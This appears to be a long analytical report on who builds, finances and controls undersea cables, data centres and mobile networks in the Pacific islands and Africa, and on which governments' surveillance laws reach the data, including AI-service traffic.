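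A second incident is better documented. In December 2020 Reuters described an internal memo about hackers who had been copying security camera footage from the African Union's headquarters. Japan's computer emergency team had warned the organisation. Researchers linked the hackers to a group they believed to be Chinese, and China's mission rejected the accusation. The memo is evidence of the theft, but the attribution to China is an inference.

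Ownership of the undersea cables would have made little difference in either case, because someone with access to a server can copy documents before any encryption protects them in transit.

### Papua New Guinea's data centre

Like the Kumul cable, the Port Moresby data centre was a Huawei project with a loan from China Eximbank, in this case about US$53 million. It opened in 2018 to hold government records. In August 2020 the Australian Financial Review published the findings of a security assessment that a contractor had written for Papua New Guinea's National Cyber Security Centre. Australia's foreign ministry had paid for the assessment, and Australia had also helped to fund the cyber security centre.

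The contractor found that the equipment did not match the intended design. The core switches, which direct traffic inside the building, were not behind the firewalls, so the firewalls would not detect an outsider reaching the switches. Support for the firewalls had ended in 2016, two years before the opening. The encryption used a method that specialists already considered broken. The contractor concluded with high confidence that outsiders could easily intercept the data. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

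Australia's funding is a reason for caution, because Australia was competing with China to supply the region's networks. The findings also reached the public through an Australian newspaper. But another engineer could check specific findings, such as a firewall's support date or the position of a switch, and Huawei's reply did not address them one by one.

The assessment documents security weaknesses but does not establish that data was stolen. A supplier might leave a network in this state to give itself access, or because it cut corners for a customer unable to inspect the work. The data centre also lacked money for upkeep. Any foreign intelligence agency, including China's rivals, could have used the same gaps.

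### What the laws allow

Access is easier for a government that can order a company to help. Upstream and PRISM operate under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It allows US agencies to target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write the procedures, a special court reviews them at least once a year, and the government then directs communications companies to assist.

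Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that the court reportedly approved the latest set in March. A company that ignores a directive can still face contempt proceedings. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the orders' last day. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress sits, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups oppose renewal without major reforms.

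The reform they want most is a warrant requirement for searches of the collected data that use Americans' names or other identifiers, which would do nothing for a ministry in Honiara or Accra. Letting Section 702 expire would help such a ministry only a little. Agencies would then generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and FISA defines a foreign government as a foreign power. It would be harder to follow hundreds of thousands of people at once, as McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, says the agencies do each year, but they could still easily get an order for a ministry they particularly wanted to watch. Most American collection outside the United States falls under a presidential order and does not need Section 702.

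The CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that extends US orders to data American companies hold abroad, is for criminal investigations. Obtaining content normally requires a warrant based on evidence of a crime. A request for a confidential cabinet paper would rarely meet that test, so FISA matters more for government secrets. The CLOUD Act gives a provider a special right to object when an order would make it break another country's law, but only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. A state without an agreement has to rely on diplomacy or on the provider raising a more general objection.

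Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Neither article requires a court's approval. Hayley Channer, writing for the Center for Indo-Pacific Affairs at the University of Hawaiʻi in 2024, concluded that Beijing can compel Chinese cable companies to provide access to network data.

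That reading is contested. In 2018 Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US telecommunications regulator, arguing that Chinese law does not let the government order equipment makers to install secret access. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse, since the company could not expect an independent court to protect it. Clarke's argument is stronger, but it concerns what the Chinese state could demand, and no published order under the law demands access to a Pacific or African cable.

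### One confidential draft

Suppose a fisheries ministry in a Pacific state is preparing to negotiate licence fees with foreign fleets. An official uploads the ministry's draft position to an American AI service and asks for a summary. The official's device encrypts the draft, and only the service can decrypt it.

| Who | Can it read the draft? | What else can it see? | Whose law matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|
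| Someone tapping the cable | No | Internet addresses at each end, time, size | The country where the tap is |
| Landing-station operator | No | The same, and which customer's line carried it | The country of the station |
| Supplier of the cable equipment | No | Much the same, if it keeps remote access | The supplier's home state |
| Supplier of the ministry's own network or servers | Possibly | Stored files and passwords, if it has a way in | The supplier's home state |
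| Cloud host | Technically, in many cases | How much computing and storage the AI provider uses | The host's home state |
| AI provider | Yes | The account, the address, the time and the reply | The provider's home state |

Phone companies often have many customers share one address, so a cable tapper may need other information to single out the ministry. The tapper can also keep the encrypted data in case a future computer breaks the encryption. To guard against this, many large internet services have been adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

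*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, showed that the size and timing of an encrypted AI reply can reveal its subject. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise conversations about money laundering across 28 models. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, the classifiers for many of the models would make no false matches but would find only 5 to 20 per cent of the relevant conversations. Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since disguised the size of their replies. An eavesdropper would have to choose a topic such as fisheries in advance, and would still not learn the fee that the ministry had in mind.

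The landing-station operator has a similar view of the traffic and knows its customers better. It can also give someone else access, willingly or under a legal order, and US landing licences can add security duties.

An equipment supplier's ability to read the draft depends on where its equipment sits. Equipment in the cable system handles the draft only in encrypted form. A server in the ministry may hold the original file, and some office firewalls decrypt traffic to check it for viruses. The Port Moresby findings are worrying because a weakness there could expose documents that nobody ever sent abroad.

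The AI provider may rent its computers from a cloud host. Contracts normally forbid the host to look at customers' data, and some hosts offer hardware that keeps the data encrypted even in memory. The host still knows a good deal about how its customers behave. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had relied on the company's own business records and had not accessed the customer's content.

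The AI provider may keep a copy of the draft. In 2025, OpenAI's standard practice was to keep API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Its staff also look at some conversations. In a February 2025 report on misuse, the company described what particular users had typed before it banned them, including people who had sought help with a tool for monitoring social media on behalf of Chinese security services.

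Deletion schedules can also change without the customer's consent. In May 2025 a US judge in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until September. It did not cover enterprise accounts or customers with a zero-retention agreement, so the official's exposure would have depended on whether the ministry had bought one of those contracts or the official had opened a free account.

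For AI use, the cable mostly affects who can collect metadata. Switching the ministry's traffic between an American-linked cable and a Chinese-built one would change who is best placed to record that the ministry uses an AI service, but neither route would expose the draft. Whether the text is exposed depends mainly on the provider's home jurisdiction and what it logs, and the security of the ministry's own computers is a separate risk. A Chinese AI service reached over an American cable would still be subject to Chinese law. To keep the text from every provider, the ministry would have to run an open-weight model on its own computers.

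The cable matters more for older forms of communication. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are not end-to-end encrypted, and neither was much of the web when the GCSB was planning full-take collection in 2009.

### What AI adds to collected data

In the same 2009 report, the GCSB listed low staffing among the obstacles at Waihopai. An agency could gather far more than its staff could read or translate, so it searched for known phone numbers and email addresses and discarded much of the rest. Language models ease this limit because they can sort messages by meaning, including messages from people nobody had thought to target.

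The clearest public example comes from Israel, where Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, built a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported in March 2025. The training data reportedly contained about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it everyday speech that commercial models handled badly. The model was meant to answer analysts' questions about the people under surveillance. Some of this came from anonymous sources, but a former military technologist had described the project in a public talk. The reporters could not establish how well the model worked or whether it was in regular use.

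The same method would be harder to apply to Tongan or Tok Pisin, because an agency would have much less material to train on. However, much Pacific government business is in English, which general-purpose models already process well. These models can't read encrypted traffic, so they help an agency most with phone calls, text messages, stolen files and any data a provider must hand over.

Some AI companies restrict the use of their models for surveillance, but these limits may not protect foreigners. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance, but said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, the category that would cover spying on a Pacific or African ministry.

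## 2016 to 2022: security outweighs price in the Pacific

Australia and the United States treated the possibility of China intercepting traffic on Pacific cables as reason enough to intervene, but no published evidence shows that it has done so. Between 2017 and 2022 they steered two island cable projects away from a Chinese builder, and Australia financed the sale of the region's largest mobile operator to an Australian company. The island governments in the cable projects received private warnings and then an offer to pay for an alternative, although neither project had a published rule against Chinese suppliers.

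### Solomon Islands and Huawei Marine

Solomon Islands, a country of about 650,000 people, relied on satellites for its internet and international calls in 2015. That year Xtera, an American company, won a US$45 million contract to connect it by cable, with funding from the Asian Development Bank. Xtera beat Huawei Marine and Alcatel for the work with a plan to combine new and refurbished cable (Clark 2018, *Australia Dumps Huawei From Pacific Cable Project*). Xtera filed for bankruptcy in late 2016.

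The customer was the Solomon Islands Submarine Cable Company (SISCC), owned 51 per cent by a state investment corporation and 49 per cent by the National Provident Fund, which holds the country's retirement savings. In July 2017 Huawei (2017) announced that SISCC had signed a contract with Huawei Marine at a ceremony that Prime Minister Manasseh Sogavare attended. SISCC had held no new tender, neither side disclosed the price or the source of the money, and the Asian Development Bank took no part. The South China Morning Post's *Solomon Islands drops Chinese tech giant Huawei for billion-dollar undersea cable* dates the deal to late 2016, which would mean SISCC turned to Huawei very soon after Xtera failed. The secrecy caused enough suspicion that Sogavare publicly denied taking a bribe.

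The cable would have landed in Sydney. Australia had already kept Huawei out of its national broadband network, though in January 2018 it still let the company supply mobile equipment. It sent the head of its security service to brief Sogavare in person. It could also stop the cable more directly, by refusing the permit needed to bring it ashore.

Sogavare lost office in November 2017. The next prime minister, Rick Houenipwela, had criticised the Huawei deal, but talks with Australia had begun before the change of government. In June 2018 Houenipwela attributed the decision to "some concerns raised with us by Australia" and gave no details. Jonathan Pryke of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubted that Solomon Islands or Papua New Guinea cared much about Australia's national interest. He thought that each wanted a cable to help its economy and that Australia's offer provided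 one.

### The terms of the Coral Sea Cable

Australia first paid Vocus, an Australian telecommunications company, A$2.48 million to study a cable that would serve both countries. Vocus then won the main contract, worth A$136.6 million according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Contract signed to deliver undersea cables to Papua New Guinea* (2018), and hired Alcatel Submarine Networks to supply the cable. Global Infrastructure Hub's *Coral Sea Cable System* puts the total budget at about A$200 million (US$131 million).

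The cable was ready in December 2019. It is 4,700 km long, with four fibre pairs that run 2,500 km from Sydney to a junction in the Coral Sea. Two pairs continue to Port Moresby and two to Honiara. Each country started with 200 Gbit/s and could eventually use 20,000. The project also built a 730 km domestic network from Honiara to three provincial centres.

Australia's money came as a grant, with these terms:

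| Matter | What the three governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Cost | Australia pays two-thirds. On the shared trunk each island state pays a sixth, and on its own branch a third. |
| Ownership | An Australian-registered company owns the cable, and the three countries hold equal shares in it. |
| Capacity | Each island state's cable company has the right to use two fibre pairs for 25 years and keeps the revenue. |
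| Running costs | The two cable companies must cover them, including Telstra's landing services in Australia. |
| Resale | They must sell capacity to licensed operators on fair and non-discriminatory terms. |
| Landing stations | Separate agreements set technical standards for the stations in both island states. |
| Australian control | Australia keeps a decision-making role in ownership and operation, to protect the link to its own critical infrastructure. |

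The last term is a security condition. Without it, Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands could outvote Australia two to one, for example on a sale of shares to a Chinese company. The condition gives Australia a say over the cable, and the treaties Australia signed with Pacific states from 2023 extend further into their telecommunications.

The two island states together paid about A$67 million, or roughly A$33 million each if their branches cost about the same. Clark gives A$86 million as the estimated cost of the earlier Solomon Islands cable to Sydney. Honiara therefore paid well under half that estimate and took on no Chinese debt. Huawei's price never became public, so it is unknown whether the connection was also cheaper than Huawei's offer.

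Papua New Guinea's wholesale prices fell 90 per cent between 2013 and 2017, so most of the decline came before this cable existed. The regulator then capped the price on the new cable at the equivalent of US$52 for 2020 and US$21 for 2023. Solomon Islands had more to gain because it was moving from satellite to its first cable. Global Infrastructure Hub estimates a 6,000-fold increase over the capacity the country was using in 2019, which implies that the whole country had been sharing about 33 Mbit/s.

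Huawei remained in Solomon Islands. Sogavare returned as prime minister in 2019, and the government later took a concessional loan of 448.9 million yuan from China Eximbank for a national broadband project to build mobile towers, which it announced in 2022. AidData lists Huawei among the companies carrying out the project. Australia had kept Huawei out of the undersea cable, the part of the system that mattered most to Australia, but the towers probably matter more for the privacy of people in Honiara because they carry ordinary calls and text messages.

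Australia is also supporting a second international cable for Solomon Islands. According to AIFFP's *Strengthening Solomon Islands’ digital connectivity*, it will cost US$72.71 million and run 1,015 km to join a Google cable.

### The East Micronesia tender

The next dispute concerned Nauru (Naoero in recent official documents), Kiribati and the Federated States of Micronesia (FSM). Nauru, Kiribati's capital Tarawa and the FSM state of Kosrae all relied on satellites. The World Bank's *Phase 4 of the Pacific Regional Connectivity Program* (2017) compared three cable routes. The shortest would have linked Tarawa to the Marshall Islands for US$16.9 million, with Kiribati paying all of it. The longest, at 2,070 km, would have run from Tarawa through Nauru and Kosrae to Pohnpei, the FSM's capital island, for US$42.2 million. Kiribati would have paid a third of that, about US$14 million, so the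 longer cable would have cost it less while also connecting Nauru and Kosrae.

All three routes joined HANTRU-1, a cable that runs to Guam, an American territory with large military bases. HANTRU-1 also serves Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, where the US Army has a missile test range. The United States therefore had an interest in who built the new cable.

Three companies bid for the US$72.6 million project: HMN Tech, Alcatel Submarine Networks and NEC. HMN Tech was the renamed Huawei Marine, and most of it now belonged to Hengtong Optic-Electric, a company listed in Shanghai. Barrett and Tian (2021), in *Pacific undersea cable project sinks after U.S. warns against Chinese participation*, a Reuters report, learned from two unnamed sources that HMN Tech had bid more than 20 per cent below its rivals. If HMN Tech's price is *h* and a rival's is *r*, then

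*h* < 0.8*r*, so *r* > 1.25*h*

and the rivals were more than 25 per cent dearer than HMN Tech. A rival's bid of US$60 million, for example, would mean that HMN Tech asked for less than US$48 million. The actual bids are not public, and US$72.6 million was the value of the project.

The United States had warned the island governments that a Chinese builder would be a security threat. In a diplomatic note to the FSM, reported by Reuters in December 2020, it said the reason was that Chinese companies must cooperate with China's intelligence services. The warning was based on Chinese law and included no public evidence about HMN Tech's equipment.

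All three island states had representatives on the committee that assessed the bids, and the development banks checked that the committee followed their rules. Under those rules HMN Tech was well placed to win. One of the sources, quoted in the Taipei Times, said the committee declared all three bids non-compliant because there was "no tangible way to remove Huawei". The World Bank described the result neutrally, saying that the bids had not met the requirements of the tender documents. By June 2021 the tender had ended without an award.

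If the sources are right, the island governments used a technicality to reach a result that the tender rules did not otherwise allow. The bids from ASN and NEC, which nobody had opposed on security grounds, failed along with HMN Tech's, and the islands had to start again.

### Australia, Japan and the United States pay

In December 2021 the three governments announced that they would fund the cable. That month Australia's lender, AIFFP, considered its business case, *East Micronesia Cable Project*. It put the cost at up to US$80 million for a 2,070 km trunk, with branches to Nauru and Kosrae, serving about 120,000 people. At that maximum, the cable would cost about US$667 a person, or US$38,600 per kilometre of trunk, although the budget also had to cover the branches and landing stations.

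The population figure looks high. The World Bank counted 73,000 people in 2015 on Tarawa and the nearby islands that a microwave link could connect to the cable, and Nauru has about 11,000. Kosrae has fewer people than Nauru, so the total is below 100,000. The rest of Kiribati's people live on distant islands that the cable does not reach directly.

American funds could go only to the FSM's parts of the cable, apart from some technical assistance. Japan would give individual countries grants for up to a third of the total, and was interested in paying for the landing stations and Nauru's branch. Australia would cover the rest, between US$33.5 million and US$45 million. It planned to pay the cable builder directly once the three islands' cable companies had confirmed the work and Australia's foreign ministry had accepted the invoice.

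Yu (2026), in *The Owners Behind a Pacific Cable Partnership*, objects to accounts that treat the islands as mere recipients. The islands' state-owned companies signed an agreement to build, own and run the cable together in April 2019, well before the three donors stepped in. They own it in equal shares, according to the East Micronesia Cable System's *Project Objectives*. The objection is fair, and it applies to the choice of builder too, since the island companies signed and held the contract. But they chose a supplier with money from three governments that did not want a Chinese one.

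They chose NEC, one of the losing bidders in the first tender, and signed in June 2023. The cost rose repeatedly:

| When | Cost | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | US$42.2 million | The cable without landing stations | World Bank |
| 2017 | US$54.5 million | The cable, advice and project management | World Bank |
| 2021 | US$72.6 million | The project put out to tender | Barrett and Tian |
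| December 2021 | US$80 million | The whole project under the new donors | AIFFP |
| After NEC's contract | US$95 million | The whole project, now 2,250 km long | AIFFP |

The last figure, from AIFFP's *Improving digital connectivity in the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati and Nauru*, is 31 per cent higher than the value of the failed tender. The table does not show how much of the rise came from excluding HMN Tech, because the estimates cover different things, the final cable is longer, and prices rose generally in those years.

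The islands did not pay the difference. The new package was all grants, with up to A$65 million of the A$135 million coming from Australia. But Kiribati and Nauru would not have paid much under the earlier plan either. The World Bank's US$20 million for Kiribati was a grant, and RNZ reported that the Asian Development Bank's funding for Nauru's share was too. About 95 per cent of Kiribati's grant came from a regional fund. Only about US$1 million came from its own World Bank allocation, which it could have spent on something else. A cheaper Chinese cable would therefore have saved the banks far more money than it would have saved Kiribati.

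### What the delay cost the islands

The World Bank had planned to close its Kiribati project in November 2022. Australia's business case moved the cable's opening to the last quarter of 2025, but the builder missed that date too. NEC handed over the finished cable in May 2026 (NEC, 2026). Nauru's connection went live on 24 June, and mobile and home customers were to move to it over the following weeks (Tawanakoro, 2026, *Naoero's east Micronesia cable goes live, ending reliance on satellite internet*).

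The exclusion of HMN Tech explains only part of the delay. NEC took about three years from signing the contract to handing over the cable. At the same speed, a builder that signed in mid-2021 would have finished in mid-2024, so the failed tender delayed the cable by up to two years. The tender may account for less than that, because a Chinese builder would also have faced a legal dispute involving the FSM's telecommunications companies. Nauru and Kiribati wanted the dispute settled first to ensure they could use HANTRU-1 at cost, and AIFFP warned in December 2021 that one or more of the three countries might pull out.

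The price of those two years can be estimated from the AIFFP business case, which quotes wholesale prices from 2016: US$1,800 per Mbit/s a month in the FSM and US$700 in Kiribati. The FSM has since connected its other states by cable, and the World Bank's *Completion and Learning Review of the Regional Partnership Framework* (2026) reports that its price fell to US$61. Kiribati was using 150 Mbit/s in 2016, so with US$61 as the cable price:

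extra cost = 150 × (700 − 61) = about US$96,000 a month

Over two years that comes to US$2.3 million, or about US$19 for each person in Kiribati. This may be too low, because Kiribati was already buying more capacity by 2017, or too high, because satellite prices have probably fallen since and Kiribati's own cable price will include the cost of reaching Pohnpei.

The larger loss was forgone internet use. In 2016 Kiribati paid US$105,000 a month for 150 Mbit/s. At the FSM's later price, the same money would buy about 1,720 Mbit/s, more than eleven times as much. *Micronesia internet use surges twenty-fold after World Bank rollout* (Tawanakoro, 2026) reports that internet use in the FSM grew twenty-fold from 2014, while cables reached two more of its states. The FSM also opened its market to new companies in the same period, including Starlink, so the growth was not due to the cables alone.

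The missing capacity probably did little to keep people in Tarawa from using a chatbot, but it held back services that need video or many uploads. Kiribati's 150 Mbit/s could carry about 2,500 text questions and answers a second, far more than the country would send, but only 15 live video streams or about 27 of an AI agent's screenshots a second. The delay also came in the years after 2022, when people elsewhere were taking up AI tools.

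PINA's *All Pacific Islands Forum Members now linked to global undersea cable network* (2026) reported that by August 2026 all 18 members of the Forum, the region's main intergovernmental body, had a cable connection, and that Australia had committed more than A$500 million (US$351 million) to cables in the Pacific and Timor-Leste since 2018.

### The Digicel Pacific purchase

Australia spent far more on Digicel Pacific, a phone company that ran mobile networks in Papua New Guinea, Fiji, Samoa, Tonga, Vanuatu and Nauru. Its owner was willing to sell, and press reports named China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned operator, as a possible buyer, though no Chinese offer became public. The Australian government approached Telstra, which said it would buy only if the government shared the financial and strategic risk.

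Telstra announced its purchase of Digicel Pacific in October 2021 and completed it in July 2022. Telstra paid US$270 million of the US$1.6 billion price, and the Australian government provided the other US$1.33 billion through its export credit agency, in loans and securities that work partly like shares. Telstra still owns all the ordinary shares and runs the business. The government's contribution was nearly four times what it has committed to all Pacific cables since 2018, but it expects a return on the Digicel money, while most of the cable money was grants.

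The purchase of Digicel mattered more for surveillance than either cable. A mobile operator holds its customers' call records and locations and can access the content of ordinary calls and text messages. Under Chinese ownership, Digicel could have faced pressure from Chinese intelligence to hand over such data from six countries. Under Telstra, an Australian company holds the same data, in a region where Australia and New Zealand already collect intelligence. Digicel is still subject to local licences and laws in each country, but a small regulator would struggle to detect a foreign parent's access to customer data, whether the parent was Chinese or Australian.

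Because people in much of the region usually get online by phone, the purchase gives Telstra influence over what they pay to reach AI models, though no control over the models themselves. Telstra could make AI services cheaper by lowering data prices, or favour one service by not counting its use towards customers' data limits.

### Was the security case strong enough?

A government can have good reason to exclude a Chinese builder even though no interception has been proven. A cable lasts about 25 years, and its owners often depend on the builder for software, spare parts and repairs throughout. Small island companies would struggle to check whether the builder had kept a way into the system, and a Chinese builder would be subject to China's National Intelligence Law. If the owners found a problem after ten years, they could not easily replace equipment on the seabed.

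The Guam argument is weaker than it first appears, because HMN Tech's equipment would have carried traffic from Nauru, Kiribati and Kosrae, not the traffic already on HANTRU-1. To reach American military data, an attacker would have needed a route from the new branch into the Pohnpei landing station or the system that manages HANTRU-1, and then a way past the encryption. Carefully separating the two systems would have reduced that risk. The tender could also have required the islands to buy the onshore equipment from a different company, as cable owners often do. That would not have satisfied Washington, because the seabed repeaters would still have been Chinese.

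China's foreign ministry answered that governments should give companies from all countries a non-discriminatory business environment, and that Chinese companies had "always maintained an excellent record in cybersecurity". The second claim is hard to accept on the ministry's word alone, and the poor security of the Huawei-built data centre in Port Moresby counts against it, though that was a different kind of project and HMN Tech had since changed owners. The complaint about discrimination is better founded. HMN Tech entered a tender whose published terms allowed it to compete, offered the lowest price, and lost for a reason apparently absent from those terms. If the banks and island governments had announced a security requirement at the start, HMN Tech could have judged its chances before bidding, and one of the other two companies could have won in 2021.

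Failing to write the condition down harmed the islands more than the condition itself did. The HMN Tech bid would have saved them little money, and they ended up owning a working cable. But the danger Washington described was mainly to American facilities, while people in Tarawa, Nauru and Kosrae waited up to two years longer for an affordable connection.

Solomon Islands has weaker grounds for complaint. Xtera's bankruptcy caused the first delay there, and the Australian cable was ready 29 months after the Huawei contract was signed, a normal time for a project of that size. The country gave up the Huawei contract under pressure and got a large subsidy in return.

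In both cases, the islands lost the option of using a Chinese builder for a cable that joins an American or Australian one, but they kept some room to choose. Solomon Islands later borrowed from China for its mobile network. According to the Island Times, Kiribati switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in 2019 and Nauru did so in January 2024, yet both kept the cable that Australia, Japan and the United States were paying for.

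Excluding that builder lowered the risk of surveillance by China but not by others. Traffic from Tarawa would have landed in Guam, a US territory, whoever laid the cable, and traffic from Honiara lands in Sydney.

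## 2018 to 2025: rival builders on the African coast

African operators had more cables on offer than the Pacific islands did. The design capacity of the cables landing in Africa grew from 31 terabits per second in 2012 to 788 in 2023, according to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Chinese companies built some of the new cables, several of them with Chinese loans. Google and Meta led two that make up about 40 per cent of the 2023 capacity. Groups of telecommunications companies, which had paid for most earlier cables, ordered others. The United States used grants and warnings to change the choice of builder for one of these, SeaMeWe-6.

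| Cable | Route | Builder | Owner | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | Cameroon to Brazil, 5,900 km | Huawei Marine | Camtel and China Unicom | China Eximbank loan |
| PEACE | Pakistan to France, with a branch to Kenya, 15,000 km | HMN Tech | Peace Cable International Network | Private investment |
| SHARE | Senegal to Cape Verde, 720 km | HMN Tech | Senegalese state | Probably a China Eximbank loan |
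| Equiano | Portugal to South Africa, over 12,000 km | Alcatel Submarine Networks | Google | Google |
| 2Africa | Around Africa, linking it to Europe and the Middle East, 37,000 km | Alcatel Submarine Networks | Meta and seven telecommunications companies | The owners |
| SeaMeWe-6 | Singapore to France, 19,200 km | SubCom | More than a dozen companies | The owners |

### Cameroon's cable to Brazil

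The South Atlantic Inter Link (SAIL) belongs to two state-owned operators, Cameroon's Camtel and China Unicom. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 3.06 billion ‘mixed credit’* traces the deal from a partnership agreement in October 2015 to the start of service in November 2018. China Eximbank lent about 3.06 billion yuan, or 85 per cent of the cost. China Unicom, Camtel and the cable's builder, Huawei Marine, were to provide the rest.

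AidData could not find the loan's interest rate or repayment period. It is also unsure whether the two operators' joint venture borrowed the money directly or the Cameroonian government borrowed it and passed it on. If the government borrowed it, taxpayers owe the debt even if the cable earns nothing.

The price looks high. AidData values the loan at US$502 million in 2023 dollars, which implies about US$590 million for the whole project, or US$100,000 per kilometre. SeaMeWe-6 cost about US$31,000 per kilometre, and a cable with two landings would normally cost less per kilometre than one with a dozen. But the total comes from a single press report and may include more than the cable.

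Camtel hoped to carry other countries' traffic across the Atlantic. In Huawei's own magazine, Maidment described Camtel as "at the helm" and reported that its general manager, David Nkoto Emane, was confident the right mindset, strategies and technologies would overcome the main challenges. In 2019 Equatorial Guinea's state infrastructure company signed a contract with Huawei for a link to Brazil through SAIL. Camtel was still planning a trip to Brazil to attract investors some time after the opening, according to ITWeb Africa's *Camtel preps Brazil mission to woo potential telco investors*.

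Two months after SAIL opened, Cameroon stopped paying its debts to Eximbank. The bank held back new disbursements, and in July 2019 the two sides agreed a new repayment schedule, according to an AidData entry on an earlier broadband loan. It is unclear whether the new schedule covered SAIL. Even so, in March 2026 President Paul Biya authorised another Eximbank loan, of about 1.35 billion yuan, for the national fibre network (Onyeagoro 2026).

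### PEACE and SHARE

Kenya is connected to the Chinese-built PEACE cable but did not buy it. TeleGeography's *PEACE Cable* lists Peace Cable International Network as the owner, except for branches owned by operators in Cyprus and Malta. HMN Tech built the cable, which opened in March 2022. It also lands in Egypt, Djibouti and Somalia, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Peace cable linking Europe and Africa*, which describes it as part of the Digital Silk Road. Huawei says it sold its whole stake in HMN Tech in 2020, but TechCentral reported that Huawei was a shareholder in Hengtong, HMN Tech's new parent.

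Kenyans involved in the PEACE cable presented it as one more cable among several. Converge Digest's *PEACE subsea cable lands in Mombasa* quoted Mugo Kibati, then chief executive of Telkom Kenya, as calling investment in submarine cables strategically important. The East African's *Kenya unveils $399m internet cable hoped to unlock digital economy* quoted Bitange Ndemo, a professor and former senior official who had seen all six of Kenya's cables arrive and looked forward to a seventh and an eighth. It also reported that Telkom Kenya operated and maintained five of the six. A Kenyan company could therefore monitor and manage the shore end of most cables, whoever had built them.

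The SHARE cable runs from Dakar to Praia in Cape Verde and belongs entirely to the Senegalese state, according to Converge Digest's *SHARE cable links Senegal and Cape Verde with 16 Tbps capacity*. Neither side published the financial details at the launch in 2020, according to ITWeb Africa's *It’s a go for Senegal Horn of Africa Regional Express project*.

The money probably came from a 1.05 billion yuan loan that Senegal signed with China Eximbank in February 2018 for a programme called Smart Senegal. The programme's five parts were police surveillance, school networks, citizens' service centres, public wifi and a submarine cable. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.05 billion government concessional loan* lists an interest rate of 2 per cent over 20 years, with no repayments for the first five, but AidData assumed these terms from the type of loan. An HMN Tech executive linked SHARE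 to Smart Senegal in Capacity Media's *HMN Tech finalises marine installation of SHARE cable*, which gave early 2022 as the expected start of service.

SHARE was late. In January 2023 Cheikh Bakhoum, head of the state IT agency, said that it was nearly 95 per cent complete and would start with 100 Gbit/s for the government and large operators (We Are Tech Africa, *The Senegal-Cabo-Verde optic fiber interconnection project is 95% completed*). On AidData's assumed terms, the first repayment was due the next month. Senegal's full ownership also ends at Praia, and its traffic has to continue from there to Europe or South America on cables that others own.

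The same programme paid for a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, which Huawei built. At the opening in June 2021, President Macky Sall said that Senegal must quickly bring home the state data it kept abroad, according to China Global South Project's *Senegal Launches Digital Sovereignty Initiative With New Chinese-Backed Data Center*. The move puts government files under Senegalese law, but on equipment from a company subject to Chinese law. Georgetown University's *Chinese Huawei Group and the Building of Senegalese Digital Grammar* also describes Huawei's long role in the government's internal network, which links 53 sites. As in Port Moresby, who supplied the servers and internal network matters more for surveillance than who built the undersea cable. The centre opened with 1,000 terabytes of storage, which is useful for records, but Senegal would need specialised chips to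 run a large AI model.

Chinese policy banks gave African governments a practical reason to choose Huawei by offering credit that made the purchase affordable, as the scholar Henry Tugendhat explained in South China Morning Post's *African nations continue to put trust in Huawei for data management*. Kenya, for instance, obtained US$173 million of Chinese finance in 2019 for a Huawei data centre at Konza, a planned technology city.

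### What Google and Meta own

Google's Equiano cable lands in Togo, Nigeria, Namibia, South Africa and the island of Saint Helena. Its design capacity is 144 Tbit/s, and Google expected it to deliver up to 20 times more than the region's earlier cables (Google's *Equiano’s next stop is in Nigeria*). According to ITPulse, it was the first cable on its route to use space-division multiplexing, which shares the repeaters' electrical power among more fibre pairs, so that each pair carries somewhat less but the whole cable carries more for the money.

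Google needs local partners to bring its Equiano cable ashore and sell capacity on it. In Nigeria it chose WIOCC, the company that development banks had financed to sell capacity on EASSy, according to Condia's *WIOCC lands Google’s Equiano cable in Nigeria*. In Togo it worked with a state company, Société d'infrastructures numériques, and CSquared, a private network company (Google's *The Equiano subsea cable has arrived in Togo, first stop in Africa*). Togocom, the country's main operator, then signed a contract with CSquared Woezon for Equiano capacity (Ranjan 2023, *Togocom Bolsters Connectivity with Strategic Contract Signing for EQUIANO Submarine Cable*). The contract entitles Togocom to some of the cable's capacity, while Google decides how much of the rest to keep.

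The 2Africa consortium includes some African companies, among them Telecom Egypt, WIOCC and Bayobab, which is part of the South African group MTN. China Mobile International, Meta, Orange, Vodafone and Saudi Arabia's main operator are also members, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Members get capacity at cost and decide whether to sell it. Non-member companies in landing countries have to buy capacity from a member.

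Meta kept four of the sixteen fibre pairs for itself, according to *African Subsea Cable Trends* (2025), a post on a capacity broker's blog. The cable's design capacity is 180 Tbit/s, so the other owners share:

12/16 × 180 = 135 Tbit/s

Divided equally among 25 landing countries, the capacity comes to 5.4 Tbit/s per country, enough for 540,000 live video streams with an AI assistant at 10 Mbit/s each. In Nigeria this would serve about one person in 400 at once, though Nigeria also has other cables and the owners don't divide capacity equally by country.

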